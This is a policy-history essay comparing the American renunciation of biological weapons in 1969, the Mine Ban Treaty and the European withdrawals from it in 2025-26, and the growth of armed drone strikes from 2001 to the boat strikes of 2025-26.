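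Meselson wrote up the argument for Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Meselson (1969) observed that American nuclear forces could already destroy whole populations, so germ weapons added nothing as a deterrent, and that the main American interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them. If the new Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, a state without nuclear weapons might turn to germ weapons instead. Meselson believed that none had yet done so, but he warned that American testing and the large production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, had probably made other governments doubt that the weapons would stay unused.

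Meselson asked what other countries would learn if the United States decided to keep its biological weapons, whereas the usual fear in disarmament is of being the only country to disarm. The officials at the October meeting all accepted his premise that a country could acquire biological weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones.

It is uncertain how much Meselson affected the November decision. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* attributes a significant role to his friendship with Kissinger. But Laird had asked for the review, the science advisers had reached the same conclusion, and a Johnson-era paper in the State Department's records had already proposed keeping biological weapons from additional countries. Kissinger already thought these weapons were of little use to a nuclear power.

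Meselson has a stronger claim to credit for the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The November order had not settled whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. By Meselson's account, Kissinger drafted a compromise that would have allowed toxins made by chemists, and Nixon rejected it in February 1970 after reading a passage in Meselson's paper about the president's credibility. Kissinger said afterwards that nobody much cared about toxins.

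### Why chemical weapons stayed

Nixon decided in the same memorandum to keep chemical weapons. The two programmes had the same critics, president and review, so comparing them isolates the effect of military value unusually well.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet threat, as Kissinger's staff saw it | Unclear, with very little intelligence | Better documented, and ahead of the United States in Europe |
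| Case for retaliating in kind | Too slow, and redundant beside nuclear weapons | Would make the attacker's troops fight in masks and protective clothing too |
| Decision of November 1969 | Renounce all use and keep only defensive research | Renounce first use and keep a stock to deter and retaliate |
| End of the American stock | Destroyed in about three years | Destruction completed in 2023, under a treaty with inspections |

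Even Meselson thought the United States needed chemical weapons until the Soviet Union gave up its own. A weapon is easier to give up when it has little military value, and in 1969 the generals, or at least most of their civilian colleagues, saw military value in chemical weapons but not in biological ones.

But a weapon's military value depends on what else a country has. Biological weapons were redundant for the United States because it had nuclear weapons, and a poorer country with a nuclear-armed enemy might judge them very differently. Davis complains that Nixon's 1969 announcement misled people into thinking the weapons could not be controlled and had never worked. A foreign government that believed the weapons worked and could be controlled had no reason to follow the American example.

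### What the United States destroyed and what it kept

The army destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years. The government turned part of Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick, into a cancer research centre and converted the Pine Bluff plant to research on toxic chemicals. This gave some of the staff and their congressmen a reason to accept the change. A later president could have reversed Nixon's order, but in 1974 the Senate approved the treaty that followed it, and a 1990 law made it a crime for Americans to develop or possess such weapons.

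The CIA kept a small stock of agents and toxins in breach of Nixon's order to destroy them, and the public learned of it only in 1975, from the Senate's Church Committee. Richard Helms, who was director of the CIA when Nixon gave the order, told the committee that he had known of the decision.

The exception for defensive research was deliberate. At the October meeting Vannoy insisted that nobody could test a defence without an offensive weapon to test it against. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, suggested drawing the line at the engineering that would allow quick production. Ronald Spiers of the State Department thought that offensive research, even for defensive purposes, was inconsistent with the British draft treaty. Nixon's memorandum permitted study of any "offensive aspects" needed to work out defences.

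That leaves much to the judgement of the researchers and of anyone watching them from abroad. It also keeps dangerous material in laboratories. After letters containing a biological agent killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI traced them to a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from.

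### The 1972 convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and to destroy or convert what they have. The treaty provides for no inspections, but a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, which Bernard Baruch had refused to accept for atomic weapons.

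American officials accepted this because they had already decided to disarm. William Cargo of the State Department remarked at the October meeting that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that after a unilateral step, Washington could support the treaty for whatever benefit it brought. By this reasoning, the United States would lose little even if other countries broke the treaty.

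The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the convention's official texts, broke it from the start. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid an enlarged weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but his own team disproved it at the site in the 1990s. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run since the convention began, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* recounts.

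The American renunciation did not cause Soviet biological weapons research, which went back to the 1920s, but it may have encouraged it. Wampler suggests that Moscow suspected the United States had never really stopped, citing the loophole for defensive research and the CIA's hidden stock. Soviet planners may also have seen a chance to be the only side with biological weapons. Davis blames Western governments for what came next, because they closed intelligence desks, moved or retired the people who understood the subject, and assumed that biological weapons were no longer a problem once they had given them up. In 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk accident, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

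For nearly twenty years, then, the United States had disarmed while the Soviet Union cheated, which is the situation governments fear in a security dilemma. The United States did not rebuild its arsenal when it learned the truth, because its nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack of any kind, and so Kissinger had asked Vannoy the right question.

The United States stopped its own use of biological weapons, repealed the permission and destroyed the stock, apart from what the CIA hid. It did not achieve the fourth part of withdrawal, keeping the weapons from others. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, built a secret programme in the 1980s and admitted its extent to UN inspectors only in 1995. Still, the spread that Meselson feared has been limited. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a clear trend away from such weapons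 among large states and few recorded uses since the convention. The convention may deserve some of the credit, but the weaknesses that put off American commanders must also have put off others.

Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. The administration doubted that the protocol could catch cheats and feared that it would put defensive research and commercial secrets at risk. Meselson blames the drug industry's lobby, which he says opposed factory visits without asking the companies. The head of Merck told Meselson that he would have welcomed the visits.

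Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to decide on a secret programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side finds out. If anyone raised that objection in Moscow in the early 1970s, it did not stop the Soviet programme.

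## Anti-personnel mines, banned in 1997 and readopted since 2025

By 1969 few officers wanted biological weapons, which made them fairly easy to give up. Anti-personnel mines are a harder test of a ban because armies wanted them. A minefield slows attacking infantry, pushes them onto ground that the defenders' guns cover, and protects anti-vehicle mines from soldiers trying to remove them. It also reduces the number of troops needed for defence, which matters most to a small army with a long border.

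A mine comes close to what Jervis called a purely defensive weapon, since it cannot advance into anyone's land. But an invader can still use mines to hold territory it has seized. In 2023, Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian offensive to recover Ukrainian territory.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes anti-personnel mines as weapons that explode in response to a person's presence, proximity or contact. A soldier arms the mine and leaves, and the victim sets it off, so it can injure a farmer twenty years later as easily as a soldier during the war. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), clearance teams in the Balkans are still removing mines from the 1990s, and the contamination in Cambodia dates back to the 1970s. Local authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear explosives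 from the Second World War.

### What the 1997 treaty achieved

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities that Human Rights Watch helped to found, began work in 1992. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, led the negotiations that followed, and more than 120 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It came into force on 1 March 1999.

The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, clear the mined ground they control and help victims. The treaty therefore covers all four parts of withdrawal for its members. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier sets off by command.

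Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly report, counted 166 member countries, of which 94 had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The ban also influenced the United States, which refused to join because it said it still needed mines in Korea. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and spent more on clearance than any other country.

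Members have been much slower to clear land than to destroy stocks. They reported releasing 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, but 80% of that came from non-technical survey, in which teams conclude from records and interviews with residents that the ground holds no mines. In 2025 deminers worldwide physically cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. About 95% of that land was in member states. Croatia has declared itself free of known mines, three decades after its war. Most of the members that still have clearance deadlines have been clearing land for twenty years or more. Greece and Ukraine both missed their deadlines for destroying stocks, so Ukraine still had anti-personnel mines when Russia invaded in 2022.

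### Five exits and a suspension

No country had left the 1997 mine ban treaty before 2025. That March, ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland's prime minister announced that the country intended to leave too. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the United Nations.

| Country | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
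| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave this way because, under Article 20 of the treaty, a country that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains a member until the conflict ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 proposing withdrawal, but in July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva in December. They declared in their final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, which did not attend, to keep engaging with them.

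The general law of treaties lets a state suspend an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A defender of Ukraine's position could argue that nobody in 1997 foresaw an invasion on this scale by a neighbour outside the treaty. But Article 20 exists because the drafters foresaw that countries at war would want their mines back, so the other members had the stronger legal argument, though they had no means of enforcing the treaty. Ukraine had already accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States in late 2024, and Landmine Monitor 2026 found that it had been using such mines.

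The wartime rule in Article 20 may have helped to keep the treaty's rules in force during wars, but it also encourages governments to leave early. A country that waits for an attack loses its right to leave, so one that expects an attack has a reason to leave in peacetime, when the threat is only a forecast. The five governments knew Ukraine's position when they decided.

### The argument over leaving

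The five governments based their case on Russia, which has never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively across Ukraine, so in a war the ban would bind only the defender. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called Russia a long-term threat to Finland and Europe shortly before the army announced its purchase of new mines. The mines are meant to make the country harder to invade, according to Johnsen's *Ruster opp med én million miner* (2026). Finland says it will keep them in warehouses in peacetime and lay them only in an emergency. On this reasoning, mines would endanger Finnish civilians only if Russia invaded, when they would be one danger among many. Alfred Gerstl, a specialist in international relations at the University of Vienna, told DW's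 *Southeast Asia uneasy as European states quit landmine ban* (2025) that the war in Ukraine had shown European governments how useful mines can be in national defence.

Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and had destroyed more than a million mines by 2015, although Russia was outside it throughout, so Russia's absence cannot be the whole explanation. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Finland's leaders feel more vulnerable, and Jervis would expect a state's sense of vulnerability to decide whether it accepts being the only one to disarm.

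Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch answered that the five countries were putting their own civilians at risk, and that their experience of old mines made the choice "hard to fathom". She wanted them to spend the money on clearing mines, caring for victims and keeping people out of mined areas. Mark Hiznay, who edits the ban policy section of Landmine Monitor (2025), warned that clearing new mines can take decades. A group of 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, also cautioned against leaving the treaty. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that in October 2026 campaigners wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop Finland and Poland from buying mines.

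Alma Taslidzan of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines also disputed the military case, telling DW that "landmines do not deter invasions". Ukraine's experience supports her, since Russia invaded even though Ukraine had never finished destroying its mines. But the Russian minefields of 2023 are good evidence that mines can slow an invasion. Those fields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. The five governments needed to show how much anti-personnel mines add to anti-vehicle mines, artillery and drones, and the public debate has produced little evidence of that.

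Supporters of the ban also fear that other countries will follow Europe's example. Phil Robertson, a human rights advocate who works on Asia, expects governments in Southeast Asia to cite Europe if they restock mines. Barbora Valockova of the National University of Singapore thinks the immediate effect on mine clearance there will be small. So far no other country has followed the five out of the treaty, and Lebanon has since joined, bringing the membership to 162. The treaty's president, Eunice Tembo Luambia of Zambia, responded to Poland's plans in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*. She said that members facing improvised mines laid by armed groups on their own soil have kept to the ban. None of those members, however, faces an army like Russia's.

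### Who mines and leftover explosives hurt in 2025

Landmine Monitor 2026, published on 24 November, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020. Of these, 1,955 died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the total, and children made up half of the civilian victims whose age was known, according to B.T.'s *Antallet af ofre for landminer er det højeste i fem år* (2026).

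The 6,929 casualties include those from unexploded bombs and shells as well as mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes them partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. New use did contribute in several countries, but production and acquisition by the five European states cannot have, because three of them left the treaty four days before the end of 2025 and the other two left in 2026. Finland expects its factories to start production only by 2028.

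The Monitor counts victims by country and type of device, not by when the device was laid. The country figures still give a fair idea of which casualties came from new mines and which from old wars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,279 | 6,929 | Mixed |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | New mines, laid by the army and its opponents |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | Mines and ordnance left over from the civil war |
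| Ukraine | 293 | 275 (preliminary) | New mines and other ordnance from the current war |

Syria's increase of 587 casualties equals nine tenths of the worldwide increase of 650. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, civilians went home, many of them to contaminated land. In ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, one of the Monitor's authors, called the situation in Syria "a post-war crisis". Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty, had the most casualties for the third year running, although its recorded number fell. The Ukrainian figure may rise, because it comes from a preliminary list, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), which gave Myanmar only 745.

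Many of the casualties in 2024 came from devices outside regular armies' stocks. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077 casualties. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Anti-vehicle mines, cluster munition remnants, other unexploded ordnance and unidentified devices caused the remaining 2,662.

The Monitor also found new use in 2025 by Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries, most of which are treaty members. Thailand accuses Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines on their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. The casualty figures come from places where people have laid mines, so they are a reason to worry about what the exits could lead to, but they do not measure any harm the exits have caused.

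### Mines that switch themselves off

Engineers have tried to design mines that become harmless without anyone removing them. A self-destructing mine blows up after a set time, usually hours or days. A self-deactivating mine runs on a battery and cannot fire once the battery is flat. American designs combine the two, so a mine whose timer fails still stops working when its battery runs out. During the treaty negotiations, the United States sought an exemption for the self-destructing mines that protect its anti-vehicle mines, but did not get one. The treaty bans any mine that a person's presence sets off, however briefly it stays live.

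The United States still prefers "non-persistent" mines. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memo on 2 December 2025 that removed geographic limits on American mines and let commanders decide when to use non-persistent ones. The memo replaced a stricter policy from 2022.

The best-known field record comes from the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon claimed that one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about twelve. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 in just one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors, or at least one in sixty of all the mines scattered. Dead batteries had probably disabled most of them, but deminers cannot tell by looking and have to treat every one as live.

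Even so, a design that removes 98% of the mines within days is much better for the people who live there afterwards. If a million mines had the Kuwaiti failure rate, about 17,000 would remain in the ground, whereas a million ordinary mines would all remain. The land would still have to be searched before anyone could farm it safely. The battery is the sounder of the two ideas because it makes the mine harmless simply by running down, without relying on a working timer.

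Neither feature takes the weapon as a whole out of use. The countdown starts only when soldiers arm the mine, so stored self-deactivating mines stay usable until their parts degrade. The government is still allowed to use them and can lay more. Armed groups making improvised mines would have no reason to copy the feature.

### Rebuilding the stock

Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). It had destroyed roughly as many by 2015. The army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and receive the full order in the 2030s, although The Moscow Times reports that restocking should finish by 2028. Poland is consulting manufacturers about deliveries in the millions, and the Polish firm Belma wants to make the mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne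 wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Lithuania also plans to produce mines.

The ban held for over twenty years even though armies valued the mines, and it continued to hold in most of the world after 2025. The five countries that withdrew did so within four years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Under the treaty, they had destroyed their stocks and given up the legal right to use mines, but their engineers could still make them and Russia still had them. Finland will need several years to rebuild its stocks, so destroying them did delay its return to using mines.

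Most of the new Finnish mines will arrive years after the invasion that prompted the order, whether or not the war in Ukraine is still going on. About six Finnish companies can make them, and the army wants enough factory capacity to raise output quickly in a crisis. If relations with Russia improve, a future government could rejoin the treaty, but it would have to close those production lines and destroy a million mines again.

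## Armed drones after September 11

The United States fired a missile from a drone thirty years before it did so in war. On 14 December 1971 an Air Force squadron in California launched a television-guided Maverick missile from a modified Firebee, a drone normally used as a flying target. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* calls this the first launch of an air-to-ground missile from a remotely piloted aircraft. The Air Force never put the armed Firebee into service, and it lost interest in drones once American forces left Vietnam. In 1971 the Navy retired its own armed drone, a small helicopter that could carry torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs but never used either in combat.

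A later version of the armed Firebee was awkward to launch and recover. Arms control was also an obstacle, according to Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*. The 1979 American-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons treated this version as a cruise missile, so each one would have counted against the American quota. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched cruise missiles in terms broad enough to cover an armed drone, and Congress then restricted the Pentagon's drone office to "nonlethal" aircraft.

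The armed Firebee, a wartime weapon, fell out of use without a campaign against it. No commander had fought with it, so none missed it, and it had to compete for money with crewed aircraft. But other people still wanted armed drones for different reasons. In the mid-1980s the CIA's new counterterrorism centre secretly built a drone that could carry small rockets, hoping to find American hostages in Lebanon and to strike at Libya. According to Fuller's *The Origins of the Drone Program* (2018), the project lost its sponsors because of the Iran-Contra scandal. The Army cancelled a similar drone in 1990, and its designer, Abraham Karem, went bankrupt. General Atomics, a California company, acquired his designs for $1.8 million and hired him, and its next drone was the Predator.

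### From camera to missile

The Predator began as a slow surveillance drone with a four-cylinder engine. It first flew in 1994 and went to Bosnia a year later. In 1996 Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, tried to set aside $10 million for testing guided weapons on drones, which he called "the next logical step". The Pentagon opposed the plan and Congress dropped it.

The Air Force came back to the idea because of NATO's war with Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. NATO kept most of its pilots above 15,000 feet for safety, and from there they struggled to find Serbian vehicles. A Predator could fly lower and see them, but the controllers watching its video had to describe each target to the pilots. Pilots complained that controllers told them to look for an orange roof when they were flying over a great many orange roofs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth*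 (2009). On 14 April the Air Force gave Big Safari, a small office exempt from most procurement rules, three weeks to fit the Predator with a laser designator, which marks a target with a beam. On 2 June a Predator crew marked a building where a Serbian vehicle was hidden, and an attack aircraft bombed it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

The Air Force then took the lasers off the drones. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, explains that the command in charge of the drones put the lasers into storage because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had led American air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, took over that command in February 2000 and was furious when he found out. On 1 May his headquarters announced that it would bring back laser designation and also arm the drone, which it too called "the next logical step".

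The Air Force gave up a drone capability after both Vietnam and Kosovo, mostly because nobody had written it into the peacetime programme. One general who remembered the problem reversed the second decision within a year.

Jumper's plan to arm the Predator came from his wish to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it, not from the hunt for Osama bin Laden, whose followers had bombed two American embassies in 1998. When officials estimated that the work would take five years and $15 million, he offered $3 million and three months. Big Safari chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile that weighed about 100 pounds and was already in stock in the thousands. Government lawyers had to decide whether an armed Predator counted as a cruise missile under the 1987 treaty, and they eventually cleared it. A Predator first fired a Hellfire in flight on 16 February 2001.

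In the autumn of 2000, crews flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice filmed a man they took to be bin Laden, but the government could not organise a strike in time. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wanted armed Predators there by March 2001.

### The objections to targeted killing

Technical problems, disputes over funding and legal doubts kept the armed Predator in the United States until September. An executive order banned assassination, and officials saw little difference between that and targeted killing, the deliberate killing of a chosen individual. In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the American ambassador to Israel, said that the United States opposed Israel's "extrajudicial killings" of Palestinian militants. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, thought it would be a "terrible mistake" for his agency to fire the weapon. On 4 September the Bush administration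 agreed to send the armed drone to Afghanistan but put off deciding who would fire its missiles.

On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the CIA kill people on a list of important targets. On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew operating a drone from the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his home to a compound in the countryside. Their missile destroyed a vehicle and killed about two men, presumably his bodyguards.

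Historians differ over how much the attacks of September 11 changed. Fuller argues that the drone programme was not a reaction to the attacks. President Reagan had issued a directive calling for the "pre-emptive neutralization" of terrorist groups, and his CIA director, William Casey, had said that striking people planning an attack was not assassination. The Lowy Institute's *US killing by drone* puts more weight on a change of definition. Assassination stayed forbidden after 2001, but the US government reclassified the killing of a terrorist leader as a lawful act of war.

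Both accounts fit the dates. Some officials had wanted such a weapon for fifteen years, and the Air Force had finished it by the summer of 2001, but Tenet and others objected to using it until the attacks. The emergency of 2001 led to permission to use an existing weapon, unlike the emergency of 1939 to 1942, which had led to funding to build the atomic bomb.

### A law with no end date

Congress gave the other half of the permission on 14 September 2001, when it passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) describes how party leaders negotiated the text directly with the White House, without the usual committee reports. The White House had asked for power to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression against the country. Legislators cut this because they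 thought it would let a president attack almost anyone. The Senate then passed the bill by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1.

The U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The law names no enemy or country, and it has no expiry date. The House rejected a motion to require the president to report on his actions every 60 days.

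Congress had tried to limit whom the president could fight, but it left him to decide who met the description. Government lawyers soon read the law as covering "associated forces", a phrase that is not in its text, meaning groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight. Bradley and Goldsmith (2017) note in *Obama's AUMF Legacy* that al-Qaeda affiliates had by then sprung up in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Somalia. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the law to Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch but had since broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. *Authority Will Not Sleep*, a newsletter article from Foresight by Meridian, counts at least 22 countries where the government has cited the law for military operations, not only air strikes.

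The lawyers' argument was reasonable, since otherwise a group could escape the law by splitting or changing its name. Congress also had many chances to object, and Vladeck, a constitutional scholar, describes its failure to change the text as acquiescence in a drift of war powers to the president.

Some politicians tried to replace or repeal the authorization. In 2015 President Obama sent Congress a draft law for the war on Islamic State that would have expired after three years, but neither chamber voted on it. In 2023 the Senate voted to repeal two authorizations for war with Iraq (Harris, 2023, *Senate votes to repeal Iraq war authorizations*). The House did the same by 261 votes to 167 in September 2025, according to Common Dreams, and the repeal became law that December. Both authorizations concerned the government of Saddam Hussein, which had fallen in 2003. The 2001 law is still in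 force, and Slayton (2025), in *Democrats Will Regret Not Stripping Trump’s Dangerous War Powers*, blames President Biden and Congress for wasting a chance to end it.

Some still call for repeal, including Dixon (2026), who argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the law "beyond any reasonable interpretation". Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in the Bush administration, thinks the law matters much less than it did. In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026), he points to the decline of some terrorist groups and the near end of American detention of suspects, among other reasons. He also observes that presidents have found they can rely on Article II of the Constitution instead, which makes the president commander in chief. If he is right, the president would keep using force under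 Article II even if Congress repealed the law.

### From al-Qaeda leaders to drug boats

| Strikes | Target | Aircraft | Legal ground the government claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, November 2002 | Suspected al-Qaeda planner | CIA drone | Armed conflict with al-Qaeda |
| Pakistan, 2004 to 2018 | Al-Qaeda, Taliban factions and unnamed fighters | CIA drones | 2001 authorization and self-defence |
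| Baghdad, January 2020 | Iranian general Qassem Soleimani | Military drone | Article II and the 2002 Iraq authorization |
| Kabul, August 2021 | Supposed Islamic State bomber | Military drone | 2001 authorization and self-defence |
| Caribbean and Pacific, since September 2025 | Alleged drug smugglers | Drones and crewed aircraft | Article II and a claimed armed conflict with criminal groups |

The Yemen strike was the first drone strike outside a country where American troops were fighting. A CIA drone hit a car and killed six men, including an American citizen and Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the United States blamed for the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000. Yemen's government had agreed to the strike, but Asma Jahangir, the United Nations expert on executions, called it a clear case of extrajudicial killing.

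The CIA used drones in Pakistan for a new purpose from the start. Its first strike there, in June 2004, killed Nek Muhammad, a militant whose main enemy was the Pakistani army. Mark Mazzetti, an American journalist, reported in *The Way of the Knife* (2013) that the agency killed him as a favour to Pakistan, which in return opened its airspace to the drones.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London organisation that compiled press and local reports, counted 430 strikes in Pakistan by 2018. It estimated that they killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. The pace rose sharply in 2008, Bush's last year, and peaked in 2010. According to the Lowy Institute, Obama oversaw more strikes in his first year than Bush had during his eight years in office.

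Part of the increase came from the CIA's attacks, from 2008, on people whose names it did not know. In these attacks, which officials called signature strikes, it targeted groups of men who behaved like militants, for example by training at a known camp or travelling in an armed convoy. In March 2011 a signature strike hit a gathering in the village of Datta Khel and killed about 40 people. Pakistani officials said that most of them were tribal elders and others meeting to settle a dispute over a mine, while American officials said that they were militants. In January 2015 the CIA attacked an al-Qaeda compound without knowing exactly who was inside and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

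The military made a similar mistake in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and interpreted its stops and the loading of containers as preparations for another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks and admitted the error only after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

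The largest change of purpose began on 2 September 2025, when American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people on board. WOLA (2025), a human rights group in Washington that opposes the strikes, keeps a tally based on government announcements. By 30 November 2026 it had reached 249 deaths in 70 strikes, including a strike that day that killed six. President Trump ordered 19 of the strikes, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered 14, and Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, ordered the rest. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026) reported in October that the strikes had killed at least 240 people.

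The government keeps secret which aircraft it uses. *Killing Spree*, a WOLA report by Isacson and Walsh, cites a New York Times analysis that concluded from the videos that the military was using both armed Reaper drones and crewed gunships. *Trump attacks Venezuela*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, cites unnamed American sources who said that Reapers had carried out most of the strikes by the beginning of 2026.

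Before September 2025 the Coast Guard and Navy stopped suspected boats with warning shots or by shooting out the engines, then arrested the crews. They still do this alongside the strikes. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that interceptions had failed because cartels expect to lose about 2% of their cargo. Isacson and Walsh find that the strikes have had little or no effect on the cocaine trade.

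A secret Justice Department memo of 5 September 2025 contains the legal case for the boat strikes. According to newspaper reports, it argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with 24 criminal groups the government has designated as terrorist, which would make the people on the boats lawful targets. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to get approval from Congress within 60 days of starting "hostilities", but the administration maintains that the strikes do not count because they put no Americans in danger. The government is therefore justifying the killings as part of an armed conflict while telling Congress that there are no hostilities to vote on. Many legal experts call the strikes murder, and Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reports that their legality is still disputed.

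The Obama administration had already used the argument about hostilities in 2011, when its lawyers told Congress that air and drone strikes in Libya could continue past 60 days, partly because Libyan forces could hardly hurt Americans. Higgs expected crises to leave behind this kind of precedent, although Libya was a NATO campaign under a United Nations mandate and the boats are civilian vessels.

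In the boat strikes, the government reused a method from the drone campaigns, in which officials designate a group as terrorist, declare an armed conflict with it and kill people based on secret evidence. Claire Finkelstein, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has linked the strikes to two decades of drone killings that blurred the line between policing and war. Drones were not essential to the strikes, since crewed aircraft took part in them. Repealing the 2001 authorization would not have prevented them, because the government does not rely on it.

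### Who else has armed drones

Barrie and colleagues counted at least 20 countries with armed drones in 2021 and noted that armed groups had them too. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the TB2 drone, has since signed export contracts with more than 30 countries, so the number of countries with armed drones is almost certainly higher today.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz's statistical study *Droning On* (2017) compared countries year by year to examine which ones acquire drones. It found that countries with territorial disputes or terrorism at home were more likely to seek them. Democracies and dictatorships were both more likely to pursue armed drones than regimes in between. Technical capacity also mattered, and prestige seemed to matter little.

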